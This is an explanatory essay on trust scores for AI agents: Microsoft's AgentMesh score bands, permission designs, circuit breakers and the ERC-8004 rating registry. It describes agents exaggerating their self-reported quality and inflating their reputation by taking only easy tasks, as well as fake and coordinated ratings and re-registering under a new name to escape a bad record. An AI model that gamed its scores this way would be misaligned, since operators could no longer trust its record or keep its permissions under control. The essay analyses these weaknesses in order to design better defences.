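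The company could instead reset the score to 0.5 after each update and check the agent's work more closely for a while. But an agent with a score of 0.2 would then gain from any update, however trivial, which is the problem Jøsang and Ismail describe for traders who change their names. To prevent this, the company could reset only scores above 0.5 and let agents with lower scores raise them through good work, although it would then take longer to notice that an update had fixed a bad agent.

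## Should a trust score decide what an agent may do?

A good record is a reason to check an agent's work less often. Some designers go further and let the score set the agent's permissions, so that an agent with a high score gets tools that a newcomer doesn't. Administrators then have fewer permissions to assign by hand, and an agent that starts to misbehave can lose access automatically. But anyone who can raise the score can also get the permissions that come with it.

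### Score bands in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in spring 2026. It checks agents' tool calls against policies, and its AgentMesh component gives each agent an identity and a trust score from 0 to 1000. Imran Siddique, the toolkit's creator, argues in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* that dividing agents into trusted and untrusted is too crude for systems in which agents constantly change.

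Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives this formula:

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,C + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,B + 0.15\,I$$

All four parts run from 0 to 1000. $C$ measures compliance with policy, and each violation lowers it by 50. $T$ measures success at tasks, and each failure lowers it by 100, with triple weight for work on live systems. $B$ falls by 200 for each anomaly, such as a burst of activity. $I$ depends on whether the agent's credentials are current and somebody has verified its human sponsor. The total can rise by at most 50 points a day, and an agent needs seven days of observation before it moves up a band:

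| Score | Band | Typical permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1000 | Verified partner | Full access, including delegation to other agents |
| 700–899 | Trusted | Writing data, using sensitive data |
| 500–699 | Standard | Reading data, changing non-sensitive data |
| 300–499 | Probationary | Reading data, using a few tools |
| 0–299 | Untrusted | Nothing, or work inside a sandbox |

Companies can also set a minimum score for each kind of action. For general business use, Microsoft suggests 500 for writing data, 600 for sending email, 700 for releasing software and 900 for administrative operations. An agent with a verified sponsor starts at 600, so under these settings it could send email before it has any record.

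Microsoft's documents differ on how the scores work. *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, gives the score five parts instead of four and starts every new agent at 500. Under the guide, an agent with a score of 900 that does nothing for 30 days would still have at least 854. Under the specification's default settings, it would lose two points an hour and reach the minimum of 100 in about 17 days.

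Another weakness of the specification is that the software assumes a score of 500 when it can't look up an agent's score. An agent with a score of 250 would then count as an ordinary newcomer until the lookup works again.

### Do higher scores mean safer agents?

Microsoft's documents report no test of whether agents with higher scores behave more safely, and no other published test appears to show that they do. The more than 9,500 tests mentioned in the launch announcement are software tests. The specification requires developers to test that their programs compute scores correctly, assign the right band and respect upper limits. A program could pass all of these tests even if its scores were unrelated to an agent's chance of making a harmful payment.

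To test whether trust bands are a good basis for deciding which tools an agent gets, a company could give agents from every band the same tools in a sandbox, plant forged invoices, and count how many each agent pays. If agents scoring 900 paid as many as agents scoring 600, the bands would be useless for that decision. Records from ordinary use are weaker evidence, because low-scoring agents have fewer tools with which to do harm.

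### From harmless summaries to the payment tool

Suppose the finance department uses the guide's formula and gives the payment tool to any agent with a score of at least 800. A reporting agent that summarises paid invoices starts at 600. It writes hundreds of correct summaries and breaks no rules. After a week it can move up a band, and its score may already have passed 800. It would then get the payment tool, although none of its work has involved sending money, waiting for approval or spotting a forged account number.

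Later, when its score has reached 1000, the agent pays €50,000 to a forger whose account number has got into the vendor file. The payment broke no written rule and the bank accepted it, so the score doesn't change until the real supplier complains. If the company then records a failed task on a live system, $T$ falls by 300 and the total by 75, to 925. If it also records a policy violation, the total falls to about 907. Either way, the agent stays in the top band and keeps the payment tool unless somebody removes it manually.

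Nobody in this example tried to manipulate the score, but an agent or its developer could. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

AgentMesh has a separate alarm for sudden changes in behaviour. It compares the mix of actions in the past hour with the mix over the previous 30 days. With the default settings, one payment among 20 actions would set it off if the agent had never made a payment before. The alarm would go off whether or not the payment was correct, so somebody would still have to check the invoice.

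The department could instead collect evidence of how the agent handles payments before giving it the tool. For a trial period, the department could mix some forged invoices in with the real ones and have the agent propose payments, while a person checks them and sends the valid ones. A person would then decide whether to change the agent's role.

### Scores that tighten and scores that widen

The danger in this example comes from letting the score add permissions. A score can also be used only to remove them. Let $R$ be the permissions in an agent's fixed role and $B(s)$ the permissions that a company considers suitable for a score of $s$. The two designs are

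$$\text{tightening: } R \cap B(s) \qquad\qquad \text{widening: } R \cup B(s)$$

If a trust score can only tighten an agent's permissions, the reporting agent never gets the payment tool, because its role doesn't include it. The payment agent's role might cover payments of up to €10,000 in approved batches. With a low score, it might have to ask the user about each payment over €500. With a perfect score, it could do everything its role allows, but nothing more. An attacker who inflates the score therefore gains at most the permissions the company had already assigned to that agent's role.

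This protection depends on how the company chooses the role. If it includes the payment tool in every agent's role and relies on low scores to stop most of them from using it, the score determines who can pay, whatever the formula. The company can usefully test its choice by asking whether it would accept every agent having its full role if all the scores were wrong.

A trust score used to tighten an agent's limits can still do harm if it is too low. A competitor could lower a good agent's score with false complaints and stop it from working. For payments, a delay is usually easier to repair than a theft, but a delay at a hospital or a power company might not be so easy to repair.

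Microsoft's toolkit has elements of both designs. When one agent delegates to another, the specification doesn't allow permissions to widen, and the delegating agent can cap the other's score. However, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes new agents that start with read-only access and "earn their way up". Agents with 900 points or more get full system access, including the power to change policies, so they could change the rules that limit them.

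Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, object that systems like AgentMesh enforce least privilege through runtime policies, so a misconfigured policy can silently widen an agent's authority. They propose signing the maximum permissions into the agent's credential when it is issued, so that later policies can only restrict the agent. The criticism is a little too broad, since AgentMesh also has signed delegation chains, but it does apply to permissions that depend on configurable score bands. *InterSAGE* describes an architecture and leaves performance tests to later papers.

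Tomašev and colleagues would give agents with a high reputation standing permissions only for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they want access to last only for the duration of one task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Under their proposal, the reporting agent's score alone wouldn't give it access to the payment tool.

### Cancelling credentials after a sudden drop

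Tomašev and colleagues also propose an automatic circuit breaker. If an agent's reputation falls suddenly, or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels the agent's active tokens and those further down the delegation chain. If an attacker takes over the coordinating agent, for example, the subagents working on its instructions lose their access too.

This use of a score is more cautious because it only removes authority. It also responds to a change in the score rather than its level. By default, AgentMesh instead revokes credentials when a score falls below 300, so an agent whose score dropped from 950 to 600 in an hour would keep them.

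A circuit breaker can act only on failures that someone has noticed. In the example above, the score stayed at 1000 until the supplier complained, perhaps weeks after the payment. A monitor that watches the agent's actions might respond sooner.

False complaints become more dangerous when a drop in reputation can stop work at once. Tomašev and colleagues list such sabotage among the threats to their proposal. They suggest requiring a deposit from a client who disputes a result, which makes false complaints more expensive. But if the system waits for the dispute to end before it lowers the score, the circuit breaker is no longer fast. As a compromise, the system could suspend the tokens on a credible complaint and cancel them only after a review.

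Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. If the payment agent's token stops working after it has sent nine of fourteen payments, somebody needs a reliable record of which nine went out, or a new agent might pay those vendors again. Tomašev and colleagues present a framework but have not tested how often such a breaker would stop real attacks or legitimate work.

### Choosing agents by the quality they claim

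Some systems use scores to decide which agent gets a task. If agents report their own quality, this rewards exaggeration. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three added 0.35 to 0.45. Prakash then compared three ways of choosing an agent for each of 100 tasks, and repeated the comparison with three versions of Claude on ten reasoning tasks:

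| How the system chose | Simulated quality (0 to 1) | Claude models (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest self-reported quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest attested quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

Choosing agents by their self-reports worked worse than choosing at random. The system always picked the agent with the highest claim, so the agents that exaggerated received every task, whereas random choice gave most of the tasks to honest agents.

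The result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Prakash tried 36 combinations, and self-reports did worse than random choice in 10 of them, mostly when at least 30% of the agents exaggerated substantially. When few agents exaggerated, or they exaggerated only modestly, self-reports could still do better than random choice.

The figure for attested quality is an upper limit because the simulation gave the system each agent's true quality, with no auditor or testing service involved. A real attestation could be mistaken or out of date. In the test with Claude models, attested quality was no better than random choice. That test was very small, and Prakash created the weakest agent by limiting Claude Haiku to one or two sentences and giving it the highest claimed quality.

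By contrast, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), another draft specification, treats the score in the central registry as authoritative and an agent's report of its own score as information only. It also lets other parties vouch for an agent, but these endorsements are not yet signed, so Microsoft advises against treating them as proof.

### A public registry of ratings

A central registry works within one company, but agents from different companies may have no registry they all accept. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes putting one on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. Its three parts record agents' identities, ratings from clients, and independent checks of agents' work. Under the proposal, the amount of checking should depend on the stakes, so a medical diagnosis would get more than a pizza order.

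In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task also authorised its client to rate the agent. A later version from Ethereum kept this rule and limited ratings to between 0 and 100, but warned that people could still inflate ratings with fake identities. The rule doesn't prevent this, because an agent could authorise its accomplices to rate it.

The registry that went live in January 2026 is more open. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found that anyone except an agent's owner or operators can rate it, with no proof that they ever used it. The ratings have almost no upper or lower limit. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, a single new rating can move the average to any target $\tau$:

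$$v = (n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this but not all manipulation. An attacker could still raise an agent's average from $m$ to $\tau$ by adding $n(\tau-m)/(100-\tau)$ perfect ratings, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of ratings the agent already has. For example, five perfect ratings would raise an average of 85 over ten ratings to 90, and the median agent needed only one.

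Xiong and colleagues examined three blockchains from the start of the registry to May 2026. They looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, and treated these as coordinated:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
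| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Unrelated people may have used the same service to get their first coins, so a shared source of money isn't proof of fraud. The ratings themselves are more suspicious. Many of the largest groups gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or task.

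Among agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged ratings didn't always inflate scores. Xiong and colleagues didn't investigate whether manipulated scores caused anyone to lose money. The sums at stake were mostly tiny, with a median of $0.70 in payments per agent on Base, although that is still 259 times the cost of a false rating.

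### Making false ratings less useful

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction. The last rule would stop casual false ratings, but two accomplices could pay each other and lose only the transaction fees. The researchers therefore suggest that the cost of influencing a score should rise with the value the score protects, for example by requiring a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.

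Another defence is to choose whose ratings count. According to the docs.rs documentation for a software library that works with ERC-8004, a request for an agent's average rating must list the reviewers to include. Ratings from anyone else then have no effect, but the company needs some other reason to trust the reviewers on its list.

*AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar idea to payments. Honest agents each extend a limited amount of trust to others, and a group of fake identities can't increase the total trust that honest agents have extended to it. If that total is €500, a thousand fake identities that praise one another still have only €500 to share. The limit doesn't identify the fraudsters or prevent them from stealing the €500.

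### Starting afresh under a new name

On ERC-8004, the owner of an agent with a bad record can also abandon that record by registering a new identity. Records don't automatically follow an agent from one blockchain to another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its developer's own agent, which has separate identities and scores on three blockchains, with no proof on any of the chains that the identities belong to the same agent. Owners can transfer identities too, so a buyer could acquire a good record that someone else's agent earned.

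Microsoft requires every agent to have a human sponsor, which makes a returning agent easier to recognise. But in its guide, an agent that returns from quarantine gets a score of 300, while a newly registered agent with a verified sponsor gets 600. An owner would therefore get a higher score by registering the agent again than by having it reinstated, unless somebody compares the new registration with the sponsor's earlier agents.

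A simple remedy is to give newcomers no more authority than agents with bad records. Agents then gain nothing by changing names, but honest newcomers must work under tight limits until they build a record.

### Can a score cross a company boundary?

Even an honest score may lose its meaning when another company receives it. Bhatia and Neuman make this argument about a score for one action, such as an assistant agent's estimate that its user wants to send certain documents to a letting agency. The agency's agent receives the number 0.93 but not the conversation behind it. It has three choices:

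- It can trust the number, and so accept a judgment that another company made by its own standards.
- It can make its own estimate, which is expensive and often impossible without the user's original words.
- It can ask for the evidence, which may expose the user's private conversation and the other company's internal records.

Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the receiving agent accepts it without checking, because without a score the agent would have to judge for itself. They also conjecture that no company can pass on such a judgment without the data behind it. This matters in practice because some developers want to pass scores on. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft for an internet protocol, attaches a trust score to an agent's identity.

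One reply is that companies already rely on outside auditors in such situations. An auditor could inspect the private records and sign a narrow statement, for example that an agent made 4,000 payments between January and June and that three went to the wrong account. The receiving company would learn something specific without reading anybody's conversations. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose replacing the single score with a collection of signed credentials, each covering one skill or type of work.

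An auditor's statement is a good way to convey an agent's reputation because the receiver can find out who made it, what it covers and when the audit took place. A trust score such as 0.93 doesn't include this information. The receiver still has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the audited company for business, and the statement may no longer apply after the developer changes the agent's model.

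The reply works less well for the score Bhatia and Neuman have in mind. An auditor who read the conversation could only add another opinion about what the user wanted. Cryptography has the same limit. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone correctly carried out a calculation on hidden data. It could prove that a certain model produced the score from a certain conversation, but not that the model had understood the user.

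Bhatia and Neuman would accept a cryptographic summary of the evidence in place of the full records, but they don't know whether anyone can make one that protects privacy and is still meaningful to the receiver. If no one can, they want the sender to leave out the score. The assistant could instead send a signed record that its user had approved three named documents for this application. The agency's agent could compare that record with its own request. A request for the user's complete bank history would not match the record, and the agent could establish this without estimating trust.
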